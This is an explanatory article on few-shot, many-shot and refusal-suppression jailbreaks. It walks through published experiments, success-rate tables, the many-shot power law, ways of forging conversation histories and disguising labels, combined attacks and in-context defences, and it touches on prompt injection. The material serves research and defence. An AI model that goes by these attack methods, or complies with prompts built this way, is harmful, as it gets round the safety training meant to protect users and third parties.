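# Few-shot and refusal-suppression attacks on language models, and why they succeed

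## How language models learn to refuse, and what few-shot prompting is

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models that their developers have trained further to follow instructions and to decline some requests, such as one for help with a burglary. A jailbreak is a prompt (the text a user gives the model) that gets the model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks take a lot of computing to find, but few-shot attacks and refusal suppression require only the right wording. In a few-shot attack, the prompt contains worked examples of an assistant complying with requests it should refuse. In refusal suppression, the prompt tells the model not to use the usual words and forms of a refusal. Researchers described both in 2023. Both work because a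 refusal is text that the model has learned to produce, and the rest of the prompt can make that text less likely.

### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text in tokens, which are short fragments. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Given a string of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "The capital of Norway is", most of the probability falls on "Oslo", and a little goes to openings such as "a" or "the". The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the string, and runs the model again on the longer string. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole answer is therefore a product:

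P(answer | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Each factor depends on all the text before it, whether a person typed it or the model produced it. The opening of an answer therefore strongly influences what follows. Text that begins with "Unfortunately" tends to continue differently from text that begins with "Certainly".

Whether the model refuses also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how the program picks each token. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply has a 90% chance of opening with a refusal and a 10% chance of opening with agreement. The model then refuses every time at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it starts to comply about once in ten tries, even without an attack. Wei, Haghtalab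 and Steinhardt (2023), who introduced refusal suppression in *Jailbroken*, ran their main tests at temperature 0 to reduce this random variation and repeated some at temperature 1 as a check.

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens, roughly three pages of print. Windows have since grown to hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, which allows very long prompts.

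### Three stages of training

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the stored numbers that determine its predictions (GPT-3 has 175 billion), to raise the probability it assigns to each next token in the text. The resulting model continues documents and has no general tendency to refuse requests. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, since web pages contain lists of questions as well as answers.

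In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the same model on instructions paired with good responses until a helpful response becomes the likely continuation of a request.

Safety training then teaches the model to decline harmful requests. According to Wei and colleagues, the usual methods fine-tune the model (train it further) on human preferences and on feedback from other AI systems. Broadly, people or a second model compare several candidate answers to a request and mark the one they prefer, and training adjusts the weights to make similar answers more probable. When the request is harmful, the preferred answer is a refusal. Developers often train for helpfulness and safety in the same round.

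The safety stage does not start from a clean slate, and developers take care that it does not wander too far. Wei and colleagues point to the training objective of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 is based. Put in words, training maximises something like this:

reward for preferred answers − β × drift from the earlier model + γ × fit to pretraining text

The drift term is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β and γ set how much each term counts. The extra terms are there so that a model that refused everything and lost its ability to write would score badly. They also mean that refusing harmful requests is only one of several things training rewards, and that the model remains a text predictor throughout.

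The stages also differ in breadth. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) contrasts the extensive data behind a model's general abilities with the relatively limited data of safety training, which can leave refusals tied to the patterns in that safety data.

So when a chatbot writes "I can't help with that", it produces those words by the same computation that produces "Oslo". Safety training has made them the probable continuation of a certain kind of request. It does not add a separate mechanism that inspects requests and blocks some of them. Companies do add filters that check what goes into the model and what comes out, but these sit outside the model and are not a product of safety training. Safety training also doesn't reliably remove the model's ability to answer. Wei and colleagues say this distinguishes jailbreaks from most earlier attacks on neural networks,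 because a jailbreak draws out something the model can do rather than causing it to make a mistake.

Learned refusal holds up well in ordinary use. Wei and colleagues put 32 plainly worded harmful requests, with no attack, to two models from spring 2023. GPT-4 refused 94% of them, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused all of them. The test favoured the models because the requests came from the two companies' own red-teaming (hired or in-house attackers looking for weaknesses), and the companies had used such examples to guide safety training. The results therefore show how reliably the models refuse familiar requests, but they show little about unfamiliar wording.

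### Few-shot prompting and in-context learning

Pretraining also gives a model the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without separate training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, set out the terms. A shot is one worked example, an input together with its output. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt has several, followed by a new input for the model to complete. The paper typically used 10 to 100 shots, because that was how many fitted in GPT-3's context window. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* describes few-shot prompting as supplying a pattern from inputs to outputs.

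Suppose a harmless prompt contains three questions about the capitals of France, Italy and Japan, each answered with a rhyming couplet. The answer for France is "Where the Seine slides past the trees, Paris hums in the evening breeze." The prompt ends with a fourth question, about Norway, and leaves the answer blank. Even without an instruction to rhyme, a capable model will very probably reply with a couplet about Oslo, because after three couplets a fourth is the most likely continuation.

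This change of behaviour in response to examples is called in-context learning, although the model's weights stay the same. In a new conversation without the examples, the model will answer a question about Norway in prose again. Fine-tuning, by contrast, permanently changes the weights, and Brown and colleagues note that it typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples.

Adding examples to a prompt can improve performance considerably. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues also found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot results often widened as models got bigger, so larger models tend to benefit more from examples. Adding examples does not always help, though. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian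 Inference*, trained small models on artificial data and found that the order of the examples mattered and that a prompt without examples sometimes did better.

Researchers still disagree about how a model uses the examples. The rhyming prompt plainly did not teach the model where Oslo is or how to rhyme, and may only have indicated which of its existing abilities to use. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from pretraining, and Xie and colleagues argue that it infers a hidden concept that the examples share. On either account, the examples served as an instruction that the prompt never stated, and examples can show an assistant complying with requests as easily as they can show it rhyming.

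### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and access

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack in terms of a prompt P, which requests something the model's safety training covers. The attacker submits a modified version, P′, to try to get an on-topic answer to P. They score only whether the model answered the request, regardless of the answer's quality.

Prompt injection, which writers often confuse with jailbreaking, is an attack on an application built around a model. Willison (2024), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", insists that the two are different. By his definition, prompt injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted instructions to text from somebody the developer has no reason to trust. The model receives both as one string and may follow the wrong part. Suppose a shop's website uses a model to summarise customer reviews, and one reviewer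 writes that any AI reading the page should praise the toaster. If the summary does so, a third party has hijacked the application. The attack did not have to overcome safety training, because models don't learn to refuse to praise toasters. The consequences can be worse than a bad summary. Willison reports a demonstration by Johann Rehberger in which a web page contained instructions for a model operating a computer to download a file and launch it.

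Some writers don't distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) treats them as the same thing, and in one of its examples a user "jailbreaks" an English-to-Spanish translator by making it produce Hindi. Schulhoff (2024) writes in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he considered jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection until a conversation on X changed his mind. According to the security company Pillar Security, two widely used catalogues of security threats, OWASP's Top 10 for language models and MITRE ATLAS, still classify jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. The distinction matters because the success rate of an attack that makes a translator produce Hindi is not evidence of how easily a model can be made to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

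Attacks also differ in the access they need. An attacker with black-box access can only send text to the model and receive text back. Wei and colleagues allow their attacker only a chat interface. The attacker cannot see the weights or the training data, change the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation) or edit earlier messages. An attacker with white-box access has the model itself and can read its weights and the numbers it computes as it runs. Few-shot attacks and refusal suppression need only black-box access, so anyone who can type to a chatbot can attempt them. Researchers use white-box access to see what such a prompt does inside the model.

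Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, that a judge scores as answered. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. Counting requests can give a very different rate from counting attempts. If an attacker tries ten requests five times each and gets one answer per request, the rate is 20% of attempts and 100% of requests.

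The measured success rate of attacks can depend heavily on which attempts are counted. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which more than 2,800 people tried to make three models output a set phrase or a hidden key against the instructions in the prompt. Of the 41,596 prompts that competitors submitted, 83.2% succeeded, compared with 7.7% of the 560,161 tried in the practice area. The models and tasks were the same, but competitors had polished the prompts they submitted.

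### Where the names come from

"Few-shot" was already used elsewhere in machine learning when Brown and colleagues applied it to prompts, as they acknowledge. Three years later, Rao and colleagues listed "few-shot hacking" among their attack techniques, meaning a prompt with misleading examples. Their illustration gives a sentiment classifier examples with the labels swapped, so that kind sentences are labeled negative. The term is broader than "few-shot jailbreak" because it includes attacks like this one, which don't involve overcoming a refusal.

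Wei and colleagues introduced refusal suppression by name in the same year and tested a few-shot attack alongside it. Rao and colleagues classify both as semantic techniques, which they define as attacks that work mainly through the meaning of the text.

In the HackAPrompt paper, Schulhoff and colleagues documented 29 techniques, drawn partly from the literature and partly from competitors' submissions. They list "Few Shot Attack", credited to Rao and colleagues, directly before "Refusal Suppression", credited to Wei and colleagues. GPT-4 sorted 1,000 of the competition's prompts by type, agreeing with the researchers' own labels about 75% of the time. The results appear in a chart, and the text gives no percentage for either attack. The text names prompts that tell the model to ignore its context as the most common type after plain instructions, but the chart's caption names prompts that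 continue the context. Because the target was a harmless phrase, the competition measured how well people can override an application's instructions, which is prompt injection, and not how well they can undo safety training.

These names are still in use. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) includes refusal suppression among its six test attacks. Schulhoff and colleagues listed the two attacks next to each other but also drew a distinction that separates them. Most of the techniques they catalogued, including refusal suppression, tell the model what to do or avoid, while a few-shot attack need not contain any instruction.

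## Few-shot attacks set a pattern by example

A few-shot attack has the same layout as an ordinary few-shot prompt, with the attacker's real request placed after the last example. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, call this the In-Context Attack. (Zeming Wei led this work. Alexander Wei led *Jailbroken*.) They write the prompt as a list:

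P = [x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_k, y_k, x]

Here x₁ to x_k are harmful requests, y₁ to y_k are compliant answers to them, k is the number of shots (at least one), and x is the request the attacker wants answered.

As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal how a novel ends. A few-shot attack on that rule might contain questions about the endings of three novels, each followed by an answer that gives the ending away, and then a question about a fourth. A model that continues the pattern will reveal the fourth ending, even though the prompt contains no instruction to break the rule.

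Ordinary few-shot examples usually come from a single task, such as answering in rhyme. The examples in an attack can cover subjects quite different from the real request, because they only need to show an assistant complying. An attacker can therefore write one set and reuse it with other requests and other models. Wei, Wang and colleagues also point out that the prompt reads as natural language, so a filter that looks for improbable strings of characters is unlikely to catch it.

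### Two forms, and the access each needs

An attacker can present the examples as an invented dialogue history or as a list of pairs inside one message.

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's. In an invented history, each example is a user message followed by a compliant answer labelled as the assistant's, as if the model had written it. The attacker must therefore be able to write the assistant's earlier messages, as programmers often can when they use a model through an API (an interface through which software sends it requests). According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's service keeps no record between requests by default, so the caller sends the whole conversation each time and can write earlier assistant messages by hand. Anthropic's newer models reject a prefill, an unfinished assistant message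 placed last for the model to continue, but this doesn't block an invented history, which ends with a user message.

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers control the whole input, and visitors to some websites control more of it than the owners probably intended. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, examined 17 plugins that add a chatbot to a website. Eight of them, used on about 8,000 sites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking that it was genuine. Forged histories, which could include fake system messages, made attackers three to eight times better at getting chatbots to do things they weren't intended to do, such as write code. The study tested prompt injection, not compliance with harmful requests.

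In the second form, the attacker types all the invented pairs and the real request as one piece of text. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) explains that an invented history has to be entered this way on an ordinary chat page, where the user can write only user messages. The two forms can blur, since the text may imitate a transcript. In one demonstration in that paper, ChatGPT treated an assistant message embedded in the user's text as its own earlier reply. There is some evidence that real message labels make an attack stronger. In the tests in *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), an invented dialogue succeeded more often than the same content run together in one message, although that dialogue set up a scene and did not consist of worked examples.

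### How the attack differs from its neighbours

Other jailbreaks also depend on the text around a request. In role play, the prompt describes a character and asks the model to answer as that character. An attacker trying to break the rule about novels might choose a gossip who spoils every plot. This differs from a few-shot attack because the prompt describes the behaviour without giving samples of it. If the attacker adds some of the gossip's past answers, the prompt is both role play and a few-shot attack.

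Gradual escalation takes place over a real conversation. The user might ask about the novel's setting, then its middle chapters and finally its last page. The model writes each reply, so the attacker has to work with whatever it produces. In a few-shot attack, the attacker writes all the earlier replies before the model generates anything.

Prefix injection fixes only the opening of the answer, for instance by asking the model to begin with "Here is how it ends", whereas the examples in a few-shot attack contain whole answers. These answers may also open with an agreeable phrase, which makes it hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the opening. To examine this, Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, started every example answer with the same agreeable phrase and tested four open models. Copying the phrase and complying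 are evidently separate behaviours, at least in these models. With 64 examples, half of them harmful, Llama 3.1 copied the phrase into 51.5% of its refusals, agreeing to help and then declining. Compared with the same examples without it, the phrase raised compliance by 9 to 16 percentage points in Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3.1 but lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma 4.

The Context Compliance Attack is harder to classify. It also uses an invented history, but the history holds a single assistant reply that offers to go further, and the user accepts the offer. The attack needs the same access as an invented history of examples, yet it falls outside the definition because the prompt contains no completed request for the model to imitate. Instead, the model carries out an offer that the history attributes to it. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*,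 tested the attack on 18 models available in early 2025, and only two versions of Llama 2 resisted on all 11 tasks. The scoring was generous, since one success in five tries was enough for a task to count.

### The In-Context Attack experiments

Wei, Wang and colleagues tested their attack on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and on small versions of the open models Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen. They took requests from AdvBench, which has about 500 harmful requests, and HarmBench, a newer benchmark for comparing attacks. To make the examples, they picked 20 AdvBench requests at random and used a different jailbreak to get compliant answers from Vicuna. They repeated the procedure three times and averaged the results.

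They judged AdvBench responses by searching for typical refusal phrases and by using a model trained to recognise harmful answers. A person decided when the two methods disagreed. For HarmBench, they used only the model. The table gives the attack success rate as a share of requests, with AdvBench first and HarmBench second. A dash means that the examples no longer fitted into the context window or that the researchers reported no result.

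| Examples | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% / 19% | 0% / 3% | 0% / 9% | 0% / 11% |
| 1 | 8% / 24% | 0% / 19% | 1% / 10% | 0% / 11% |
| 5 | 45% / 59% | 12% / 38% | 43% / 43% | 1% / 12% |
| 10 | 87% / 60% | 58% / 50% | 50% / 46% | 46% / 32% |
| 15 | 89% / 62% | – | 55% / 53% | 79% / 55% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% / 65% |

*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026) cites this work for a rise in attack success from 1% to 87% on Vicuna with ten examples. The figure is correct, but it is the most dramatic result for ten examples, and it comes from AdvBench. On HarmBench, ten examples raised the same model's rate from 19% to 60%. The AdvBench results may somewhat overstate the attack's effectiveness, because the examples came from the same collection as the test requests and probably resembled them.

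A few-shot attack can use a single example, but one example usually had little effect. It did not change the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on AdvBench or HarmBench, and it changed Vicuna's by only a few percentage points, although Llama 2's rose from 3% to 19% on HarmBench. Five examples also had little effect on GPT-4, but with ten it complied with almost half of the AdvBench requests. Success rates were still rising when the examples filled the small models' context windows, and researchers later tried hundreds of examples on models with longer ones.

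Across five open models on HarmBench, the attack averaged a 59.8% success rate, compared with 58.8% for GCG, a more laborious method that uses a model's weights to search for a string of characters to add to the request. Wei, Wang and colleagues took the GCG figure from HarmBench's published results rather than rerunning that attack, so the one-point difference means little. It is still striking that a handful of written examples did about as well as an automated search.

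The table's 58% success rate for the small Llama 2 model with ten examples deserves less confidence than the other figures. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, got success rates near zero when they tried plain examples on the same model. They describe their result as consistent with what Wei, Wang and colleagues reported, but they may have had an earlier version of that paper in mind, since it first appeared in 2023 and HarmBench dates from 2024. The number of examples and the system prompt could also account for some of the gap. Zheng and colleagues, and others after them, went on to automate the choice of examples.

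These results come from 2023 models, and newer models vary widely in how susceptible they are. Polyakov and Kuznetsov had no success on GPT-5.4 with harmful examples in plain question-and-answer form, but Dai and Patel could still shift the behavior of several recent open models.

### When the examples are harmless

A prompt whose examples all show the assistant complying with requests that nobody would refuse, such as one for a soup recipe, is not a few-shot attack by the definition used here. One could argue that it should be. If a model learns from the examples only that "the assistant complies", then the type of request shouldn't matter, and soup recipes should weaken refusals as much as any other examples do.

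Dai and Patel tested this by giving Llama 3.1, OLMo 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS-20B between 4 and 128 examples as earlier turns of a conversation, varying the share of harmful ones from none to all. They put 1,404 harmful requests to each model twice, with different examples each time, and had a judge model mark each response as a refusal or not. They counted any response that wasn't a refusal as compliance, whatever its quality.

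In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance generally rose with the harmful share of the examples, so the total number of examples wasn't all that mattered. GPT-OSS-20B complied with 10.3% of the requests when it saw no examples, and its compliance barely changed with the harmful share. The pattern was similar when the researchers rewrote the harmful example requests as innocent ones with the same sentence structure, so differences of topic or style can't easily explain it.

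Dai and Patel then held the number of harmful examples fixed, added harmless ones, and fitted an equation to the results:

log-odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

N_h is the number of harmful examples and N_b the number of harmless (benign) ones. A positive β₂ would mean that harmless examples strengthen the attack. β₂ was −0.178 for Llama and −0.201 for Gemma. With natural logarithms, going from no harmless examples to 31 roughly halves each model's odds of complying. The effect was too small to distinguish from zero for OLMo, and positive but tiny (0.032) for GPT-OSS-20B.

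Harmless examples can even outweigh harmful ones. With 48 harmless examples and 16 harmful ones, Llama complied about 10 percentage points less often than with no examples. Dai and Patel suggest that the harmless exchanges steer such a model back toward the helpful and harmless behaviour it was trained for. They measured only behaviour, so this explanation is a guess.

The definition therefore reflects a real difference in how these models respond, and Polyakov and Kuznetsov likewise got no successes on GPT-5.4 with harmless examples alone. But the difference seems to depend on training. Dai and Patel also tested an earlier version of OLMo, which had been through instruction tuning but not preference training, the stage in which developers train a model on preferred and rejected answers. Adding harmless examples to harmful ones increased that version's compliance (β₂ was 0.092), and the effect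 disappeared after preference training. A model at that earlier stage apparently picks up something like a general rule of saying yes. Dai and Patel could examine only OLMo in this way because few developers release intermediate versions.

### Examples of refusing

Wei, Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse, which they call the In-Context Defence. The developer places one or two examples of an assistant refusing a harmful request before the user's message, so the user's request follows a pattern of refusal.

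The defence worked very well against some attacks. One example of refusing cut the success rate of GCG strings prepared on other models from 60% to 12% on Vicuna, and two examples cut it to 4%. On Llama 2, one example cut it from 21% to zero. Against PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, two examples cut the success rate from 20% to 2% on GPT-4 but only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna. Attackers who had the weights and could adjust their GCG strings with the refusals already in place still succeeded 40% of the time on average across the three open models, down from 65%.

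Defending with two examples increased Vicuna's running time by about 2% and GPT-4's by less. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions and helps the user, rose slightly for GPT-4 and fell slightly for Vicuna. Wei, Wang and colleagues conclude that the defence does not harm normal use, but neither MT-Bench nor the other language tasks they ran are designed to detect whether a model starts refusing innocent requests because they sound dangerous.

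Wei, Wang and colleagues also tested the two methods together on Vicuna, placing the developer's refusals before the attacker's examples. One refusal reduced the success of a one-example attack from 8% to 2%. Against ten harmful examples, one refusal reduced success from 87% to 59%, and adding a second reduced it only to 56%. The attacker had more examples and may also have benefited from their position, since Dai and Patel found that examples close to the final request tend to have more influence. Wei, Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer could place the refusals after the conversation instead.

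## How success grows with the number of examples

The small models' context windows limited how many examples the In-Context Attack experiments could use, but over the course of 2023 the longest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to 10 million, the length of several novels. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) used the extra space to put hundreds of examples of compliance into one prompt. The attack has the same structure as any few-shot attack, with a larger k. The paper's main contribution was to measure the attack over a wide enough range of k to fit a curve, which can be used to estimate how long a prompt an attacker would need.

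### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

Anil and colleagues generated several hundred compliant answers with a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. They shuffled the question-and-answer pairs and formatted them as an invented dialogue history, so the attack needs the same access as the shorter version.

The experiments used three kinds of task. The malicious use cases are requests that AI companies' usage policies forbid, in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The personality task uses yes-or-no questions to test whether the model will claim traits such as psychopathy or narcissism. In the insult task, the user asks an innocent question, such as whether the model knows anything about Cantonese opera, and the examples show an assistant replying with abuse.

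Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, Anthropic's main model in late 2023. For the malicious requests, a second copy of Claude 2.0 classified the responses as refusals or harmful answers. Its labels matched human labels about 98% of the time on a set of 2,000 responses. The table gives the share of responses that this copy classified as harmful.

| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated |
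|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 6% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

Anil and colleagues write that the attack on Claude 2.0 does not work at all with 5 examples and works consistently with 256, but their detailed figures show that results depend on the task. "Consistently" is too strong for the malicious requests, because Claude 2.0 still refused between a quarter and three fifths of them with 205 examples, the most in the table. On the insult task, about 8 examples were enough to get abuse more than half the time, and 256 got it more than 90% of the time. The researchers saw no plateau on the malicious requests up to prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens, although the success rate for discrimination requests rose only from 64% to 68% over the last step.

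The study also tested the personality questions on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. About 128 examples were enough to get these four models and Claude 2.0 to give the undesirable answer nearly every time. This is the study's evidence that the attack works on models from different developers, but it comes from the easiest of the three tasks. A model can claim to be a psychopath in one word, whereas the malicious requests need a long answer that it has learned specifically not to give.

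Another part of the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with separate code and the 200 standard requests in HarmBench. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests, as judged by GPT-4. PAIR, the best of the other black-box attacks that HarmBench's creators had tried on the same model, succeeded on 2%. The 31% may be an underestimate, because the attack did worst in categories where HarmBench has few distinct requests and could therefore supply few examples for the prompts.

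### The power law

To fit a curve, Anil and colleagues switched from counting harmful responses to measuring how likely the model was to produce them. They placed the examples and the question before an existing harmful answer and computed the probability that the model would produce exactly that answer. They then took the negative logarithm and averaged it over many questions. The negative log-probability is 0 for a response that is certain and rises as the response becomes less likely. This measure can register change long before the model complies. If a response's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, a test with a few hundred requests will record zero successes both times, but the negative log-probability will fall by about 7.

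The averages followed a power law:

mean of −log P(harmful response | n examples) = C × n^(−a) + K

Here n is the number of examples. C sets how high the curve starts, so a larger C means the attack is harder with few examples. The exponent a sets how fast the value falls as n grows, and K is the floor it approaches.

When K is 0, taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line:

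log(value) = log C − a × log n

On a chart with logarithmic scales, the line has slope −a and its height at one example is log C, so researchers call C the intercept. Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as the difficulty of the attack with no examples, but this is a loose reading because the formula gives no finite value at n = 0.

To see how the intercept and the exponent differ, suppose C = 10, a = 0.5 and K = 0. The next two columns double the intercept and halve the exponent.

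| Examples | C = 10, a = 0.5 | C = 20, a = 0.5 | C = 10, a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 7.07 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 64 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.54 |
| 256 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

With natural logarithms, a negative log-probability of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, 2.5 to about 8%, and 0.625 to about 54%. Doubling C quadruples the number of examples needed to reach a given value, so the attacker needs 64 examples instead of 16 to reach 2.5. Halving the exponent instead increases the number much more. The attacker then needs 256 examples to reach 2.5 and 65,536 to reach 0.625.

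The general rule follows from rearranging the formula. To bring the value down to v when K is 0, an attacker needs

n = (C / v)^(1/a)

Multiplying C by some factor multiplies the required n by that factor raised to the power 1/a. Doubling C therefore multiplies the number of examples by 4 when a = 0.5 and by 1,024 when a = 0.1. A higher intercept can push the required number of examples beyond what any real context window holds, but the attack can still succeed with a long enough window if the exponent stays above zero and K stays low. In the same study, ordinary safety training raised the intercept and left the exponent roughly unchanged.

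### Why the value is not a success rate

The law describes the probability of particular responses, but a model can comply in ways that the researchers did not write down. The model trained never to reveal how a novel ends could give the ending away in thousands of different wordings, and the law would describe the probability of only one of them. For a long answer, that probability is the product of hundreds of factors below 1, so it is tiny. On the malicious requests, the averages that Anil and colleagues plotted were in the hundreds. A value of 400 means a probability of about 1 in 10^174, yet with 64 examples Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to between 14% and 37% of such requests. The conversion to percentages in the worked case is therefore meaningful only where there is essentially one harmful answer, as with the yes-or-no questions.

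The value can also fall for reasons that have little to do with compliance. The same helpful-only model wrote the example answers and the target answers in the malicious-use set, so they presumably share a style. As the examples accumulate, the attacked model may become more likely to predict numbered lists of a certain length, which alone would make the target answer more probable. The experiments do not separate this effect from increased compliance.

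There is also no fixed conversion between the two measures, because a success rate depends on the number of attempts too. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of getting an answer, as in an example in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the chance of getting at least one answer in 90 attempts is about 60%.

### Model size

Anil and colleagues tested the effect of model size by attacking several models from the Claude 2.0 family with different numbers of parameters. Larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach the same value. The researchers found this worrying because developers want models to learn quickly from a prompt, and that ability seems to make the attack more efficient.

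The finding is less general than it sounds. In an appendix, the same researchers fit a different formula to an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters:

value = C₁ × (1 + n/n₀)^(−a) + C₂ × (1 + N/N₀)^(−b)

N is the number of parameters in the model, and the other letters are constants to fit. The first term depends only on the number of examples and the second only on the size of the model. If this formula is right, larger models start from a lower value and do not learn any faster from the examples, because a is the same for all of them. The formula fitted well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but not on the psychopathy questions. So whether size changes the exponent seems to depend on the task, and the evidence that it does for harmful behaviour comes from one developer's models.

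### Dialogue labels

A company might try to block the attack by looking for prompts with suspiciously many "user" and "assistant" labels. Anil and colleagues therefore tried disguising the labels in three ways on the insult task: they swapped the two labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". The changes hardly affected the slope, but they moved the intercept considerably in the attacker's favour, possibly because safety training had not covered dialogues in those formats.

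Odd speaker labels do little to protect the model, apparently because it infers each speaker's role from the text itself. The researchers used 1,000 ordinary conversations to compute the direction in the model's internal activations that separates the user's label from the assistant's. They then relabelled the speakers with unrelated words, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant. Within the first few exchanges, the model's representation of each word had lined up with the role it stood for. This happened even when the assistant spoke first, which initially pointed the representations the wrong way.

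The claim about the slope has not held up as well on harmful requests. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) ran the attack on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from 2024, with up to 48 examples. They found the same kind of falling curve as the original study when they used the standard labels. They then assumed that the company hosting the model strips out its real labels, so an attacker has to invent some. The invented labels made the slope significantly flatter on three sets of harmful questions, and close to level on two of those. The slope did not change on insults.

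The two studies agree on the one task that both tried with altered labels. Their only direct evidence on harmful questions is that real labels help the model learn from the examples. That evidence comes from one small model and fewer than 50 examples, so the difference might disappear with a longer prompt or a larger model. This is also not a fully independent check on the power law, because Panickssery worked on the original paper too.

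### Examples from a different topic

An attacker who wants help with something obscure may have no examples of it. To test whether other examples would work, Anil and colleagues kept the final requests in the deception category and varied which categories the examples came from. Examples drawn only from the discrimination category failed, but examples drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception.

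Deception was a favourable case. When the researchers repeated the test for each of the four categories, leaving out examples that matched the request weakened the attack in most of them, although it still improved as the number of examples grew. In the HarmBench experiment, examples from the same category as the request helped somewhat, mostly when the prompt contained few examples. The researchers suggest that a long and varied enough prompt might work as a "universal" jailbreak, which an attacker could put in front of any request. Their results give this some support, but the longest prompts they tried still failed on many requests, even when the topics matched.

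Examples of discrimination did not work on requests about deception, as they should have if a long series of compliant answers were enough to overcome a refusal. A model that has seen only one kind of forbidden answer seems to learn to give only that kind.

### Combining many examples with another attack

Anil and colleagues combined the attack with a prompt based on competing objectives, which sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe. They used a form of prefix injection, adding an agreeable opening to the answer in every example and to the final request. On requests about regulated goods, this raised the share of harmful responses at every prompt length they tried. In the HarmBench experiment, rephrasing the requests with other jailbreaks raised the success rate from 31% to around 40%.

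A second attack that lowers the law's intercept shortens the prompt an attacker needs. In the invented case with a = 0.5, halving C from 10 to 5 means that 4 examples have the same effect as 16 did before. This makes a high intercept less reliable as protection, because an attacker may be able to lower it without a longer prompt.

The researchers also appended a string from a GCG search to every example and to the final request. The string made a harmful answer far more probable when the prompt contained no examples, but made much less difference when it contained many. They suspected that the string worked only at the position in the prompt where the search had optimised it. In a follow-up, they ran the search with ten examples already in place and added the string only to the final request. Its effect then no longer depended strongly on the number of examples.

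### Harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve

The power law also appears outside jailbreaks. Anil and colleagues tested the model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, before any fine-tuning, on six sets of ordinary questions, including TriviaQA and several tests of common sense and logic. As they added worked examples to the prompt, the negative log-probability of the correct answers fell as a power of the number of examples.

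They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same mechanisms as in-context learning in general. If so, a developer could not easily prevent the attack without damaging the model's ability to learn from examples, and a model without that ability would be much less useful. The attack can also be explained without assuming a special flaw in safety training, since the same process that makes a model better at trivia with each example would make it better at imitating an assistant who complies.

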